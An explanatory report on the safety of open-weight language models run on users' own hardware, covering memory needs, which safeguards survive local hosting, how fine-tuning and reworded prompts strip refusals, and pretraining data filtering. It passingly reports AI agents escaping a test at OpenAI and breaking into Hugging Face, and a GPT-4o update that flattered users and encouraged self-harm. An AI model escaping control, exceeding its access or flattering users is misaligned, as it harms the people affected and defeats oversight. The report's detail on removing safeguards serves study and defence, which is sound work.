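# Safety research for language models run on users' own hardware

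## What changes when a language model runs on the user's own machine

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most people use language models through an online service. The model runs in a data centre, and the user's computer only sends the question and displays the reply. A locally hosted model runs on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, such as a laptop, a desktop computer or a hospital's own servers.

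Capable language models can help with hacking, give dangerous technical advice or produce abusive material. Companies that offer them online use safeguards meant to prevent this, but many of those safeguards run in the company's data centre rather than in the model, so a copy on a user's own machine runs without them. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) also cannot see what users ask that copy, fix a fault in it or switch it off.

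### Weights, and how a copy reaches a user

A user who downloads a language model gets mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the binary*, a paper on open models by the European think tank CFG, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Here, "parameter" and "weight" mean the same thing. During training, a computer adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's predictions fit the training text. The weights then stay fixed. To run the model, the user's computer converts the user's text into numbers and does arithmetic on them with the weights.

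An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are harder to inspect and edit than the open-source software they are often compared with, as the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) points out in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. Programmers can read source code line by line and find the part they want to change, whereas weights are large tables of numbers. A user can train them further or compress them, but cannot look up a line that makes the model refuse a request. Developers usually keep the training data secret too.

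A model typically reaches a user's machine like this:

1. The developer posts the weights on a download site, most often Hugging Face, with a licence and a description known as a model card.
2. Other people post altered copies, usually compressed ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, compressed community versions followed soon after, according to Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*.
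3. The host, meaning the person or organisation that will run the model, downloads one of these copies.
4. Running software loads the weights into memory and passes text in and out. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* recommends three such programs: vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. For small models the work can be much lighter. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes ordinary users installing a program called Ollama and typing a single command.

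A hosted model requires none of this. The provider keeps the weights, and the user's program sends each request over the internet to an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Moonshot's model card describes a hosted API in the widely used OpenAI format, and its sample code for a local copy uses the same format, so a programmer can switch from the hosted model to a local one by changing little more than the address. The local copy then runs without the provider's filters, accounts and logs.

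### How much memory a model needs

Which models a person can run at home depends mainly on memory. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers train many popular models with 16 or 32 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, at some loss of precision, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits but 4 GB at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 GB, and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB.

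These figures are minimums. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release*, a study of what people need to use a released model, that running a model takes around 20 per cent more memory than the model itself. Long texts can raise this further, because the software keeps intermediate results for everything it has read so far. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they calculate 405 GB for the weights at 8 bits and another 123 GB, or about 30 per cent more, for these results when the text reaches the model's maximum length. The weights may also take more memory than the formula gives. Moonshot compressed only some components of Kimi K2 Thinking to 4 bits, so its trillion parameters take more than 500 GB.

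The table applies the formula to models in use in 2026, with the 20 per cent allowance added.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 4 bits plus 20% | Example | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | about 5 GB | small version of DeepSeek-R1 | ordinary personal computer |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 21 GB | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | Mac mini with 64 GB |
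| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 72 GB | gpt-oss-120b | Mac Studio with 96 or 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 600 GB | Kimi K2 Thinking | two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each, or a large server |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | Kimi K3 | cluster of data-centre processors |

A small business or a keen hobbyist can now afford a computer that runs a 120-billion-parameter model. Apple (2026) announced a new version of its Mac Studio desktop in August, with up to 128 GB of memory on one chip and up to 512 GB on a larger one, the 512 GB version to follow in late October. The larger chip starts at $5,499 in the United States with 96 GB, and the step up to 256 GB costs another $4,000, according to the prices Tsai (2026) collected in *Mac Studio 2026*. Even the 512 GB machine is too small for a trillion-parameter model, because the weights alone would fill its memory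 and, as the buyer's guide *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, the operating system and other applications need room too.

A model can run on a machine with less memory than the formula requires if its file stays on the drive and parts of it are loaded when the computation needs them. One blogger whom Tsai quotes cites a speed of about 17 tokens (word fragments) per second for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model run this way on a Mac mini with only 16 GB of memory. The model's mixture-of-experts design helps, because only a small share of the weights is used to produce each token.

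That design reduces computation but not the memory needed to run the model at a usable speed. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and picks 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* reported shortly before the release that the model occupies roughly 1.4 terabytes even after compression.

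### Open weights do not have to run locally

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but hardly anyone will run it at home. The download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that data centres use for AI. 快刀青衣 estimated that 64 accelerators would cost more than 17 million yuan and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Raymond gives a lower estimate of 12 to 16 processors and 100 to 200 million yen for a server that can hold the weights and run them at a practical speed. At either price, the buyer is a company or a research institute. 爱范儿 says the real audience for such a release is cloud companies, firms that sell access to models, other enterprises and application developers. Most individuals who use Kimi K3 will presumably do so through someone else's API.

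Fewer people have run frontier models at home than is commonly believed. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, many people reported running it on their own machines. According to 爱范儿, most of them had one of the smaller models that DeepSeek published alongside it, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full model.

"Open-weight" therefore describes who may have the file, and "local" describes where the computation happens. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" only for independent hardware on site, "self-hosting" for that or a rented cloud machine, and "managed hosting" when another organisation takes care of the infrastructure. These differences matter considerably for safety. A firm that serves Kimi K3 to paying customers can filter requests, check accounts and keep logs, just as the provider of a closed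 model can, but that firm, not Moonshot, decides whether to do so. If a user runs the model on a rented machine, the cloud company can at least close the customer's account. When the model runs on the user's own computer, there is no serving firm to apply such controls and no cloud account to close.

The size of the largest models gives only weak protection against casual misuse, because anyone with money can rent the hardware to run them. Models that fit into 64 GB also keep getting more capable.

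### Why people run models locally

Vendors give privacy as the first reason to run a model locally, because a medical record or an unpublished contract need not leave the building. Apple advertises that the Mac Studio offers "complete privacy" and frees users from counting tokens, the units by which providers charge.

The savings from running a model locally are less certain than advertising suggests. Solaiman and colleagues find that long-term costs can be lower, depending on the model and how heavily the host uses it, but that the initial cost of hardware and expertise is high. For the largest models, local hosting can cost more: 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized company would pay between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of yuan a month to use Kimi K3 through the API, and millions of yuan for the machines to run it. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can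 they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut put the fall in its coding costs at 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, and that nearly six in ten senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini planned to use more such models. Neither figure shows that the models ran on the companies' own hardware, so they are stronger evidence that open-weight models save money than that local hosting does.

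Running a model locally also gives the user more control. A local copy stays the same until the user changes it, whereas a provider may alter or retire a hosted model at any time. The user may also train the local copy further without asking anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay that is neutral on whether governments should permit open-weight releases, makes the political point that open weights are the only form in which an AI can truly be its user's property. Access can also matter in an emergency. When AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open models to defend itself because, according to an executive quoted by Cybernews, it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

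Finally, a local model works without a connection, which suits ships, laboratories with isolated networks and anyone who distrusts their internet provider.

These motives are legitimate, but most of them are hard to separate from the safety problem. The privacy that protects a patient's file also prevents the developer from seeing misuse. When users keep a version that never changes, the developer can't fix its flaws.

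### What is left of each safeguard

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers from universities, companies and government institutes, explains why each of the protections that providers rely on is weaker once the weights are public. The table lists the main protections for a model that runs on its host's own hardware.

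| Safeguard | Around a hosted model | On a local machine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training (training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests) | Part of the weights, which stay with the provider | Arrives with the weights, but the host can weaken it by changing them |
| Input and output filters | The provider checks requests and answers, and the user cannot reach the filter | Absent unless the host installs them; the host can switch them off |
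| Account checks | The provider can ask who its customers are and turn some away | None; anyone who has the file can run it |
| Usage monitoring | The provider can look for signs of misuse across all its customers | Only such logs as the host keeps; the developer sees nothing |
| Patches | The provider changes the model for everybody at once | The developer can publish a new version, which each host may ignore |
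| Withdrawal | The provider ends the service or restores an earlier version | The developer can stop further downloads from its own page; existing copies go on working |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same if a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it also released in 2025. By the time of the survey, that model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies.

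Withdrawing a model after release still has some value. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview of available methods from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, notes that taking down a download slows the model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can lead people to stop using the old model sooner. Both steps work best on people who had no bad intentions.

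The hosted models in the middle column are not necessarily safe. Users can get harmful answers from them with cleverly worded requests. Some providers also sell fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples) as a service, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on removing safeguards used such services. Publishing a model's weights also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can examine the model far more closely than they could through an API alone. But if something goes wrong, the provider of a hosted model can still change or withdraw it, which the developer of a local model cannot do once users have copies.

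Safety training is the only safeguard in the table that comes with the model file. The host must rebuild the others or do without them. In a joint guide for businesses, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that an organisation running open weights on its own infrastructure may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle (reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). These controls include filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model and how often, and human oversight.

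### Cooperative and adversarial hosts

Whether anyone rebuilds those controls depends on what the host wants. A cooperative host wants the safeguards to work, such as a clinic that summarises patient notes, a school, or a programmer who doesn't want the model to leak passwords. An adversarial host wants to remove them, perhaps to write malicious software or produce abusive images. Both can download the same file, and the developer cannot tell them apart.

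The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes technical protections within the model, which are hard to separate from its other abilities, from those that surround it, such as a filter that screens answers. A host can trivially disable the surrounding kind. The Institute still recommends them because they protect against accidents, hinder unskilled misuse and give other developers something to build into their products. Most of these benefits go to cooperative hosts. A surrounding filter does not stop a competent adversarial host, who can still be hindered only by protections in the weights or by the absence of whatever the developer has kept out of them.

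Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious.

Even a cooperative host can face safety problems. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a host may damage a safeguard without noticing. The copy may also have come through third parties and lost protections that its developer put in. Hosts often have users of their own, too. If a company puts a local model behind a customer chat window, some of the people using it may not be cooperative. They have no access to the weights, so the company is in much the same position as the provider of a hosted model, usually with a far smaller safety staff.

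Safeguards for the two kinds of host also need different tests. A tool for a cooperative host is good if it catches most harmful requests, lets harmless ones through and runs on hardware the host already owns. A protection against an adversarial host must be judged by how much money, time and skill it takes to remove, and by how well the model works once it is removed.

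## Why safety training fails once users can change the weights

A model file includes the effects of safety training, but users can easily undo them because the training leaves most of the dangerous information in the weights. Anyone who can change the weights can make that information usable again, often cheaply, and may even do so by accident.

### Safety training leaves the knowledge in place

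A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the main training run, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. That text covers subjects such as chemistry and programming, and includes any dangerous material the developer didn't remove. The resulting base model continues text but has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on far smaller sets of example conversations, some of which teach it to refuse. Ordinary safety training changes how the model responds to requests and isn't designed to remove knowledge, which Casper and colleagues note is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it.

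Safety training changes a model less than its refusals suggest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model from 2023, and 96 per cent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when they made it start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, harmful answers fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Base models are trained on plenty of text in which an apology comes before a refusal, so a few opening words are almost enough to make them look safe.

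Safety training can take this shortcut because a model writes one token at a time. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening).

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so that the model gives the harmful answer 40 per cent of the time. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, that rate falls to 0.08 per cent. The model looks safe in tests, but once it is given the opening, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as before.

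Qi and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared the safety-trained and base versions at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42 per cent of cases. They suggest that common training methods cause this, because people who write example answers don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. And once a model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, further training gives it almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

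Safety behaviour also depends on very few of a model's neurons, layers and directions (patterns in the numbers that the layers compute), according to earlier research summarised in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiments suggest that the model still detects a harmful request after it has stopped refusing. Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples and measured, at each layer, how strongly the model leaned towards refusing or complying. The signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's numbers from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original lean towards refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the internal signs of harmful text get clearer as a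 long answer goes on, although the model's words barely show it.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several. One is "elasticity", a model's tendency to revert to what it learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training. Another is similarity between the new training data and the data used for safety training. These explanations are compatible, so more than one may be right.

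Developers can make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the 42 per cent fell to 2.8 per cent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a model whose safety training was staged differently suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th token of an answer as it did after standard training. But Qi and colleagues' model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Deeper refusals mainly help while the weights stay unchanged. Defences meant to survive changes to the weights need other methods, which a later section covers.

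### Deliberate removal

In 2023 it was not obvious how little effort it would take to remove safety training. Developers had used thousands or millions of data points to make their models safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to undo this by fine-tuning on 10 to 100 harmful examples. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

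Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. The same number of examples raised the Llama model's rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 80 per cent. None of the examples appeared in the test, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues later tracked fine-tuning step by step in the same Llama model. After six small updates to the weights, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the first few tokens had changed most, as the account of shallow refusals predicts.

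These models are now old, but newer work gives no sign that standard safety training has become harder to remove. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a defence and reports that, without it, training on 300 harmful examples raised five safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers from close to zero to more than 96 per cent.

Removing a model's safety training also takes less skill than it once did. Journalists at the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google, whose Gemma 3 was also tested, called such removal a known technical challenge for all open models. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the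 head of the security company Alice says that the job once needed a senior data scientist and now needs a laptop costing about $400. Alice sells safety testing, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the journalists' result is consistent with the claim.

These results show that the models became willing to answer, but not that their answers would work. A small model with no refusals may give confident but useless advice about a weapon, and removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. The safety gap, which is how much dangerous help the removal adds, is measured separately and is discussed with testing before release.

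Users can also deliberately remove safety training from hosted models. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment went through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the researchers never had the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a provider can detect and revoke such an attack, while nobody can do either for open weights. The claim about detection is optimistic given the 2023 evidence, since OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Revocation is more dependable, because OpenAI kept the altered model on its own computers and could have shut it off at any time.

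### Accidental loss during ordinary customisation

Many hosts fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A hospital may want it to follow the format of its reports, or a software firm may train it on the firm's code. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and safety fell in every case they tried, though less than when it was removed deliberately.

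Later experiments found larger losses in some cases and none in others. Guo and colleagues used two models from 2024 and as few as 100 harmless examples. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. The table gives some of the English results. "Full" fine-tuning could change all the weights, while "LoRA" is a lighter method that restricts how they can change.

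| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, through OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, full | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
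| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | 1,000 examples, LoRA | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 examples, LoRA | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,000 examples, LoRA | 83.2% | 69.8% |

The three studies used different tests or scoring rules, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The jump to 75.4 per cent also needs some caution, because Guo and colleagues went over their data five times, whereas the 2023 study went over it once with gentler settings. Their Llama model also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so a careful host might notice that something had gone wrong. But the Qwen model lost fewer than five points there, and its refusals fell almost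 as much.

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the collapse. Guo and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 10,000 further examples of refusals, which reduced harmful answers to zero. Training on 100 harmless examples then raised them to 59.6 per cent. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 harmless examples least likely to push the weights against safety, more than half the answers were still harmful. This contradicts the explanation some earlier researchers had given, that the damage came from harmless examples that happen to push the weights that way.

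LoRA is not a reliable precaution. With 5,000 examples instead of 100, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers under LoRA reached 44.8 per cent, though the Qwen model's stayed at 9.1 per cent. Hawkins and colleagues used LoRA throughout, with fairly aggressive settings, and Gemma-3-1B's rate still doubled. With milder settings, it rose to 44.1 per cent.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce safety. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that lightweight fine-tuning methods preserved, reduced or improved safety depending on the method and the model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning reduced safety in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models and improved it in UltraMedical. Qwen3-0.6B also refused more after fine-tuning, but it had refused fewer than one in five harmful requests before, and Hawkins and colleagues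 suspect that its general quality was degrading.

Models used in laboratory experiments may not resemble the ones hosts download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version, while those of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop. The Llama figure overstates accidental loss of safety because the sample includes deliberately unsafe copies and Meta's base model, which never had the safety training. Without the base model, the average drop is about 3 points. Results varied widely, with one Llama model losing 14 points and another gaining 6.

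A host therefore can't infer the effect on safety from the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary performance tests don't help much either, because Hawkins and colleagues found that changes in safety were largely independent of changes in general ability. Even safety tests can mislead. When they fine-tuned and tested Gemma-3-4B in English, its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, its compliance in Portuguese quadrupled. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores vary widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a single good result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

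Accidental loss of safety training is at least easy to repair. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This fits their finding that the model still recognises harmful requests. Accidental loss is therefore mainly a problem because hosts may not know it has happened. A clinic that tests its model after fine-tuning can find the loss and fix it in an afternoon.

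### Prompts that get round refusals

A user can also get a harmful answer without changing the weights, by wording the request in a way the safety training didn't prepare the model for. WXXI News mentions requests written as poems. Hosted models have the same weakness, because anyone who can type a request can try this.

Even unmodified models comply with some harmful requests. When *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested recent open-weight models on harmful requests without any special wording, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3 per cent of them and Google's Gemma-4-31B with 22.4 per cent. When the prompt included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance hardly changed, while the other models generally complied more as the share of such examples grew.

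Deeper refusals help here, but only partly. One kind of computer-optimised prompt worked 18.4 per cent of the time on the Llama model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from a harmful opening, down from 36.5 per cent without that training.

The attack may be the same for hosted and local models, but when the user hosts the model, nobody else can block the prompt or close the account. The user also controls the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, and Qi and colleagues point out that its settings alone can sometimes let harmful answers through. But an adversarial user often doesn't need clever prompts, because changing the weights removes refusals permanently.

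### Why a release cannot be undone

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it cannot recall the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. The safeguards in a released model therefore have to withstand methods that people invent after the release, while the downloaded weights don't change. The early experiments in 2023 needed researchers who could fine-tune a model. By 2026, a journalist could get a comparable result in ten minutes on a model that Meta had released in 2024. The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release.

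A developer's safety test results don't apply to altered copies of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a model can pass while copies derived from it would fail, and that no mechanism exists to test those copies before people use them. Each time someone fine-tunes, compresses and reposts a copy, it can move further from the version the developer tested. Casper and colleagues add that these chains of modification often cross borders, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when a copy causes harm.

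A developer or an outside researcher can still publish a fix. Han and Takahashi built a small add-on that strengthens refusals without retraining and works on many models descended from the same original. On the Llama models, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the gains came with larger trade-offs. Because a host can attach or remove the add-on at any time, it helps a company that discovers its model is less safe than it thought, but it doesn't stop an adversarial host, who will not install it.

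## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model contains dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data. If someone then removes the refusals from a well-filtered model, it will comply with dangerous requests but lack the knowledge needed to answer them.

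Only the developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and only before pre-training. A developer who later finds that some got through must train the model again or fall back on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge the model already has.

### How a filtering pipeline works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a complete pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It works like this:

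1. The developer chooses a domain and collects examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues chose biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a fairly harmless stand-in, 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had assembled along with a test called WMDP-Bio.
2. A program screens every document for telltale terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the papers, then dropped those that were also common in general biology. This left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of some 410 million web documents, went straight into the training data.
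3. A classifier, in this case a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest. Unlike a word search, it can take context into account, so it has some chance of telling a virology paper from a news story that names a virus.
4. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and makes up the shortfall with other text, so that the model still trains on the same amount.
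5. The developer trains the model from scratch. In an experiment, researchers also train a twin on unfiltered data for comparison.
6. Both models take tests of the dangerous domain and of general ability.

The full filtering pipeline added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train one model and took about a day and a half to run on 80 data-centre processors.

### Missed documents and harmless ones lost

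Two measures describe a filter's mistakes:

recall = dangerous documents removed ÷ all dangerous documents

precision = dangerous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

A filter with low recall lets dangerous text through, and one with low precision removes harmless text. Lowering the threshold for removal usually raises recall but reduces precision. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text. In the last phase of training, they rejected any document that their classifier scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

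On test documents that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. Precision was probably much lower on the real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were dangerous, a far larger share than on the web. If 1 per cent of web documents were dangerous, the list would correctly flag 0.98 per cent of all documents. It flagged 8.42 per cent, so nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents would be harmless.

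The classifier made mistakes too. It helped remove an article on oil prices that mentioned a coronavirus variant, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmers' discussion about protecting software from copying. Losing these hardly matters, but the filter also removed papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, which a hospital might want its local model to know about.

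In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, and biology was the neighbouring field they wanted to keep. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which were either left in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more biology ability than filtering documents.

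### What the filters achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter in the table below removed every document with two or more listed terms. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the two biology tests.

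| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

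Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. On the second biology test, where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models fell to around the level of guessing. They stayed 9 or 10 points above guessing on the multiple-choice test.

Part of that remainder may come from skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, but the remaining questions may contain other clues. The filtered models may also have worked out some answers from ordinary biology. The results are therefore good evidence that the models knew much less, but weaker evidence that they knew nothing.

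For open weights, the more important test is whether someone can train the knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on text from the dangerous domain for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights), using 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end. People could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often far fewer.

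When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models' scores on dangerous biology knowledge didn't change. The same kind of training quickly disabled a safeguard that had been added to the unfiltered model after pre-training. Filtering therefore helps cooperative hosts, such as a clinic that customises a model for its own use. The clinic may still weaken the model's refusals by accident, but it won't accidentally teach the model the dangerous knowledge that was filtered out.

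O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so anyone able to start one could probably run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to assemble suitable material. This barrier will be lower where the missing data are easy to obtain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on the viral genomes left out of its training data improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

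O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about the dangerous topics. This didn't clearly help, and on several tests the models did better at dangerous biology than before. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why other filters did less

Anthropic researchers published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop in general ability. Yet O'Brien has called the two teams' results similar.

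They are more similar than the raw scores suggest. Chen and colleagues measured the share of above-chance performance that filtering removed:

share removed = (score without filter − score with filter) ÷ (score without filter − 25).

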